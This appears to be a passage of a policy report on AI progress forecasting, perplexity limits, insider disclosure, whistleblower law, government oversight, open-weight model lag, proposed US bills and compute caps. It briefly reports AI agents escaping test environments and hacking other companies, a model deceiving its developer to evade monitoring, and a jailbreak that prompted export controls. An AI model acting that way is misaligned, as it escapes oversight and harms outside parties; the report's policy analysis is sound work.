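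In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity after pretraining, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The best closed models have gained about 14 points a year. If the same share applied to them, they would still gain about 7 with perplexity frozen, which is close to the pace before reasoning models arrived. Ivanov isn't sure the result transfers to closed models, and companies under a limit would put more effort into everything it didn't cover, so he treats halving the pace as the most a limit could achieve.

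Comparing companies is also hard because each company's models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a page equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, a loss of 1.0 per token for the first is equivalent to 1.25 for the second, and their perplexities will be 2.7 and 3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's own curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text.

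A company might be able to evade the limit without cheating on the test. It could hold back some of its data, stop pretraining just short of the limit, and train on the rest in a later stage with another name. An agreement would have to specify when to take the measurement, and an outsider would have to be present to take it.

The most basic problem is choosing the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Without those predictions, a company can't know whether a model will become dangerous before or after it reaches the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic could start by predicting what their next models will be able to do at a given perplexity, then publishing how far off they were. Until those predictions are good, it would be safer to test for dangerous capabilities as well, and to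 stop when a model reaches the perplexity limit or shows a dangerous capability, whichever comes first.

### Choosing a project when time may be short

Individuals and small groups can't slow the frontier, but they can decide in advance how a new forecast would change their own work. Suppose a research group has to choose between two safety projects. The long one is worth 3 if there is time to finish and use it, and 0 if there isn't. The short one is worth 1 if there is plenty of time and 1.5 if there isn't, because quick results are more valuable when nobody has time for anything better. If q is the chance that there is too little time, the expected values are:

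long project = 3(1 − q)

short project = 1(1 − q) + 1.5q = 1 + 0.5q

The two projects are equal when 3.5q = 2, so the short one is better once q exceeds 57%. A group with q at 30% should choose the long project, and should stay with it if a new report raises q to 45%. Many people who read METR's assessment in November changed their forecasts a lot, but not by enough to justify changing their work.

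The group might also divide the long project into stages. Suppose it plans to publish a usable tool halfway through. The tool is worth 0.5 even if time runs out, but the extra work lowers the value of the finished project from 3 to 2.7.

| Chance of too little time | Long project | Short project | Project in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.40 | 1.10 | 2.26 |
| 40% | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
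| 60% | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.94 |

With these numbers, the staged project is best when q is between about 38% and 63%. In November, the AI Futures Project gave a probability of 35% to 65% that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, and most of that range falls within these limits. If the project would finish at the end of 2027, somebody who finds that forecast credible but can't choose a point within it should probably work in stages. Somebody who agrees with Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, should take the long project.

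If abandoning the long project also wastes work worth 0.3, the group should switch to the short one only if q reaches 66%. It therefore has good reason to ignore small changes in forecasts, particularly since forecasters such as Ryan Greenblatt can change their numbers within a week just by thinking more.

The values of the projects are at least as uncertain as q. If the long project were worth 2 when finished, the short one would be the better choice once q passed 40%. If it were worth 5, that threshold would be 73%. A group that spends weeks debating AI forecasts but only minutes estimating what its project would achieve is probably dividing its time badly.

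Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, made a choice of this kind on 3 December. Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team would move away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. He also wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well. Both reasons would favour the shorter work even if the team's forecast for transformative AI hadn't changed, so the new priorities don't by themselves show that the team now expects it by mid-2028. Anthropic already uses monitors built on the new tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

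The 57% rule applies to one group making one choice. If every interpretability group chose short projects, nobody would be doing the work that would matter most if AI took until 2040. The tenth short project in a field also usually adds less than the first, so some groups should take long projects even when most people think little time is left. A funder can arrange this more easily than any one group can.

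### Plans that survive an early or a late arrival

Mowshowitz advises planning both for a 2027 with superintelligence and for one without it, partly because past data are noisy. A small error in estimating how fast an exponential trend is accelerating soon becomes a large error in the predicted date of an event.

Planning for both cases has drawbacks, as the comparison of projects shows. Working in stages is never the best choice for someone who is nearly certain either way. A company that prepares for every case may also prepare poorly for each. Planning for both makes the most sense when being wrong would have very serious consequences and hedging takes few resources.

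Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich by 2030, for example, still has good reason to save for retirement. Saving unnecessarily would mean spending slightly less for a few years, while stopping could leave them poor for decades if the forecast is wrong. They can also use their evenings to prepare for a world that changes quickly. Resigning from a secure job to work on AI safety is harder to reverse than taking six months' leave or changing projects within the same organisation, so it should require stronger evidence.

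A company can make similar choices about security. Better protection for model weights is useful whether a dangerous model arrives next year or in ten years. An emergency plan that depends on one expert being available in March 2027 is much less robust. When two preparations cost about the same, the one that stays useful longer is usually the better choice.

These plans still need review dates. For most people, twice a year is enough, but they should also name in advance one or two results that would prompt an earlier review. For someone who follows public benchmarks, the trigger might be three record-setting models in a row above the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Someone inside a company could choose a measure that outsiders can't see, such as how often AI makes research decisions without human approval.

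### What insiders can disclose

People inside AI companies may see those results months before anyone else, so they also have to decide when to tell others. METR's front page features a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR, gives her own reasons for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Outside auditing of a company's safety claims requires standard claims and settled methods for checking them, and neither exists yet for loss of control. If only a few evaluators see the evidence, the rest of the field can't find their mistakes or help develop the methods.

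This argument is stronger than a general right to know, because it explains why a trusted evaluator's conclusion isn't enough. It would weaken as the science matured. Engineers already agree on how to inspect a bridge, so nobody needs to see the raw data behind every inspection.

The main counterargument is that evidence about risk can also help competitors build more capable models. Cotra discusses the most extreme form of openness in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Under *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, and could ask for a ban on anything that looked dangerous. That makes sense if every party has agreed to limits, but without a deal, a company that published its training code would mostly help its competitors go faster.

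Most disclosures are far less drastic, and they differ a great deal in how much they help a rival:

| Information | Use to the public | Help to competitors |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster progress has become | High | Low |
| Perplexity of past models | Moderate | Some, since it shows how far ahead the company is |
| How often a model evaded monitoring | High | Low, though details could help an attacker |
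| How a new training method works | Low | High |

When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Pachocki wrote that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later. This suggests that a disclosure that helps rivals may also persuade them to be more open, though one example isn't enough to show that they usually will be.

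METR's experience with Anthropic shows how much redaction depends on a review's subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Its heavy redactions to METR's acceleration assessment two weeks later therefore look more like an attempt to protect useful research details than to hide criticism. But readers can't see reviews that a company has vetoed, so a few published without redactions are limited evidence of how a veto affects the rest.

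Employees have less protection than these arrangements might suggest. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

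The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices something by chance may not be covered. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably fall under that exception, since its central estimate was below two.

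A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. Anthropic has now described its threshold in a securities filing, so an employee who believed the description was false could also take the evidence to the commission.

For most concerns, it makes sense for employees to raise the matter internally first, then go to a regulator, and consider going public only if both fail. Someone who publishes first may reveal a security weakness before anyone has fixed it, or may have misread a noisy result. But waiting is also risky when models improve every few weeks. Employees can reduce both risks by deciding early what they would report, to whom, and how long they would wait for an answer. They should also talk to a lawyer before they have anything to report, while they can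 still discuss the rules without revealing a secret.

Outside evaluators depend mainly on their contracts. METR secured its right to disclose redactions before it published the acceleration assessment. An evaluator who asks for that right only after finding something embarrassing will have much less bargaining power.

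## What governments ask to be told, and what they do with it

Governments can pass laws requiring AI companies to hand over evidence that outside evaluators have to negotiate for, but few have used that power to find out how fast AI is improving. On 4 December 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, was still requesting evidence from Anthropic by letter. The company had declined to give the committee the unredacted version of METR's assessment because the hidden material could help other developers. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

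Public benchmarks mostly cover released models, so a government also needs test results from internal models, a measure of how much AI is speeding up research, and enough warning to act. How much warning it needs depends on the danger. Getting hospitals to update their software takes months. A regulator that wants to stop a company from using an unsafe model internally has to hear about the model before that use begins.

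### How much warning a government gets

Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability, a government can no longer decide who gets to use it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough estimate of how long a government has to prepare.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the gap between open-weight and closed models at about three months on 3 December, using Artificial Analysis's combined benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same kind of scores as Raschka. It finds the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open one and counts the months between their releases. By this method, the gap was nearly ten months in late 2024 and 3.4 months when the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched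 GPT-5.4.

The general and cybersecurity figures differ partly because they come from different tests. Open-weight developers may be more inclined to train towards public benchmarks. An earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. That difference is about as large as the one between Raschka's figure and Epoch AI's, though this doesn't prove they have the same cause. Cybersecurity tests also tend to involve long chains of steps, which give a less reliable model more chances to fail. And Raschka compared open models only with publicly available closed models. Including models released only to selected partners, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, would lengthen the gap.

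A lag in months can also understate how long open models will need to catch up. Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed closed ones on its capabilities index by an average of four months, and by 8 points, since January. The frontier normally takes about seven months to gain 8 points. The lag was probably shorter than that because the frontier had just risen by almost 9 points in five months. At the normal pace, open models would need about seven months to reach the level closed models had already reached.

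How much of this time a government can use depends on when it hears about a model. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the announcement. Suppose the next dangerous model follows the same pattern, and that open models match it three months after the announcement, or six and a half months after in cybersecurity:

| How the government finds out | Time since internal use began | Warning left, general abilities | Warning left, cybersecurity |
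|---|---|---|---|
| It has evaluators inside the company | None | 4.4 months | 7.9 months |
| The company announces the model | 6 weeks | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| It receives a quarterly report, at worst | 3 months | 1.4 months | 4.9 months |
| It tests the open-weight equivalent | 4.4 or 7.9 months | None | None |

A quarterly report can arrive later than a press release. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already closed the gap with the frontier, which would leave no warning at all. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest this was an exaggeration. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

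Even several months' warning is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A government that had expected this could have spent the preceding months persuading software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

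The open-weight lag is irrelevant to dangers that begin inside the company. A model can speed up research too much, or escape its developer's control, in the first week of internal use, so the only useful warning is a forecast or a test result from before that use begins.

### What the law already requires

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of a consensus among lawmakers that frontier developers should write safety frameworks, follow them and publish them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all take this approach, but they differ in what else a developer has to report:

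| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What a developer reports | Critical safety incidents; summaries of its risk assessments for internal use | Similar incidents and assessments | Training runs above a compute threshold; serious incidents; a safety framework and a report on each model |
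| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Mostly not, if a company uses a model only for its own internal work |
| What can follow | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Requests for information, tests, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or withdrawal of the model |

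SB 53 comes closest to giving a government a regular view of internal models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. But the developer writes the assessment, and the law doesn't require a figure for how much AI is speeding up research or give the office power to stop a model. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, which may help outsiders see whether such incidents are becoming more common.

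The definition of an incident is also narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or property loss. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. An agent that broke out of a test and into another company's computers might not count if it caused no such harm and didn't deceive its developer.

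In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Both companies replied, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* that neither gave all the information the lawmakers had requested. The companies could choose how much to answer because a letter from members of Congress has no legal force.

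The EU's code of practice is the only one of these instruments that calls for a forecast. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far, and explain their assumptions. The estimate goes into their safety framework, which the AI Office can read unredacted. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused when the code came out in 2025, but the AI Act itself binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act does not cover models that a company never sells and uses only for its own research. These could include the most important models if companies decide that automating research is worth more than selling access.

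### What government evaluators measure

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models themselves, so they don't have to rely on a company's written account. The British institute has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023. It also tests whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how well they can act on their own, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. It publishes general trends, results for some named models, and the software it uses to run tests.

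CAISI concentrates on abilities that affect national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It has published comparisons of Chinese and American models, including one in September 2025 that found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance and security. Its tests of American companies' unreleased models are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how often the tests have led a company to change or delay a release.

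These tests can show that a model is good at hacking, but not how much it is speeding up its developer's research. To measure that, evaluators would need the kind of records that METR saw at Anthropic, as well as enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of a rule requiring checks before release depends on CAISI's capacity to test every frontier model in time. If an agency takes four months to test a model with a three-month lead over open-weight models, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model before the results are ready.

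### Three bills before Congress

In December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | How the government would get information | What it could do |
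|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised) | Independent organisations verify companies' claims | Block dangerous models, but not set binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations verify companies' claims | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or external use | Set binding standards, block release, issue emergency orders, and require limits on the growth of capabilities or inputs |

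The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, July 2026) lists six sponsors from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised bill would not override them, and Obernolte's name isn't on it.

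The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most useful information, because its evaluators would see a model before the company began using it internally. It is also the only bill that deals directly with the pace of progress. CAISI could make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

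*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the proposed legislation as a minimum standard that states could exceed. The legislation would also provide for incident reporting, civil penalties and due process for the companies.

The bill's worst flaw is its timetable. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, AI would make three years of progress at the old pace during that wait, which is also as long as six successive three-month leads. Congress could shorten the wait by starting the reporting duties first, since a company can send existing test results to CAISI long before anyone agrees on safety standards.

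The bills also differ on who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so the answer is a competitive market of independent verifiers. Such a market could react quickly to new methods, but it would have few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and a verifier that gets a fifth of its income from one of them has a reason to avoid offending it. The institute suggests that government testing could be both faster and more independent.

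The White House is already doing some of this without a new law. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. That would make the approach harder for a later administration to drop.

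### The call to subpoena Anthropic

Congress can demand the evidence without passing a bill. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called on it to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. He thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report and learn everything else that Anthropic and Dario Amodei know.

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce documents or testify. If the recipient refuses, Congress can refer the case for prosecution or go to court. Trade secrets aren't automatically exempt, but a committee can agree to read them in private. A company would find it much harder to send a partial answer to a subpoena than to the August letters.

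A subpoena would also be fast. A committee could issue one in January, after Democrats take control of Congress, while even the quickest bill would need months. But a subpoena for existing documents would show the company's research only up to that point. Research at Anthropic has changed a great deal since METR's team left in October, and by the time lawyers had settled what the company must hand over, Congress might need a second subpoena. A subpoena would also single out the company that let METR in. Congress could reduce this unfairness, and learn more, by demanding the same measurements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research, which could be well suited to run this inquiry.

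The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is already using its own powers to investigate AI safety. In September, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency was preparing to demand information. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in October. The investigation may uncover misleading statements, but including METR could discourage evaluators from publishing assessments if doing so exposes them to legal demands.

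### Limiting research compute

The strongest use of this information would be to limit research compute. The SAFE AI Act, which refers to limits on "inputs", would probably allow this. Researchers have argued that compute accounts for a large part of Anthropic's acceleration, and a regulator can limit the number of chips more easily than the number of good ideas.

The formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic also shows how strict the limit would have to be. With a weight of 0.45 on research compute and no change in labour, halving that compute would leave methods improving at 73% of their present speed (0.5^0.45 = 0.73). Halving the speed of improvement would require cutting research compute to about a fifth of its present level (0.5^(1/0.45) = 0.21). A small cut would slow improvement only slightly, unless compute is a tighter bottleneck than the formula assumes. It might be, because AI agents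 also run on chips, so a cap that covered them would reduce labour too.

A cap also needs a reliable way to tell research apart from other uses of compute. The same data centre can run an experiment in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon, and a company could call an experiment an early stage of training. An inspector could use job records and interviews to check how the compute was used. Regulators who want the option of a cap should therefore start by collecting figures on how each company divides its compute.

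### Objections to binding rules

A sensible law would set a low bar for asking a company questions and a higher one for stopping its work. METR's plausible range for Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so a law that restricted progress based on a figure of 2 might be far too strict or far too weak. That is a good reason not to write one number into a statute. Some people object that the evidence is too uncertain, but this is a poor argument against reporting, since the range is wide partly because outsiders can see so little evidence.

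Companies also worry that their reports will reveal methods to rivals. SB 53 exempts the reports it requires from public records requests, and Byrne's request shows how a legislature can offer confidentiality. But an agency that holds the secrets of every frontier company is still an attractive target for spies. Regulators could reduce the risk by reading the details of a training method only on the company's premises.

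Most reports contain the company's own figures, a problem that confidentiality doesn't solve. A group of organisations that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate in September that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies will allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits. An auditor wouldn't have to repeat every test. If 20 of a company's 200 reported test results are wrong, an auditor who reruns 20 randomly chosen tests has about an 89% chance of catching at least one wrong result. But spot checks can't find a result that the company left out, which is a good reason to put evaluators inside the company, where they can see which tests it ran.

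Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States stopped its companies' work for six months, the three-month lead on general benchmarks could disappear. But some measures cause much less delay than others. Reporting takes staff time but hardly slows development. A two-week test before release would use about 15% of a three-month lead, and less if evaluators started during training. A strict cap on research compute could use up the whole lead, so it makes much more sense as part of an agreement with China, or at least alongside effective chip controls. People who think automated research could end in catastrophe may reasonably accept losing the lead, but they should say so openly, because these figures give no basis for promising that a cap would preserve it.

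### What monitoring has actually prompted

Supporters of monitoring sometimes count every later government action as a success for it. The record from 2026 is more mixed:

| Action | What came before it | Did monitoring prompt it? |
|---|---|---|
| US officials take frontier risks more seriously, from April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Probably, but the company did the monitoring |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Amazon tells the government about a jailbreak | Yes, but through a tip from an investor |
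| House Democrats' letters, August | Agents escape from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, since the letters ask about those incidents |
| FTC investigation, earlier in 2026 | Unclear | It can't be a response to METR's November assessment |
| SAFE AI Act outline, 19 November | Incidents, expert warnings and METR's assessment | Incidents did; the role of the assessment is unclear |
| Byrne's request, 4 December | METR's assessment | Yes, since his letter is about the assessment |

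*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in April after the announcement of Mythos, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. The timing and subject of the shift both suggest that the model's hacking skills caused it, though other things also happened that spring.

The export controls are the best example of information leading directly to a binding decision. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt recounts that Anthropic shut down access to its new models in June, after the administration imposed the controls. The administration was responding to a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). No reporting law or benchmark trend was involved. The government acted within days of the models' release, which shows that it can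 move quickly when it is told about a specific problem.

The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. Its sponsors released their outline two weeks after METR's assessment, and the draft's limits on the growth of capabilities look like a response to it. But Jacobs justified the bill by citing models that broke out of tests and hacked other companies, and Beyer mentioned recent incidents and expert warnings. Legislators rarely write a bill of that size in two weeks, so they had probably begun before METR published its assessment.

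In these cases, single events such as a jailbreak or an escape led to the most forceful responses. The only clear result of METR's assessment, which measured a trend, has been a request for the parts that Anthropic had redacted.
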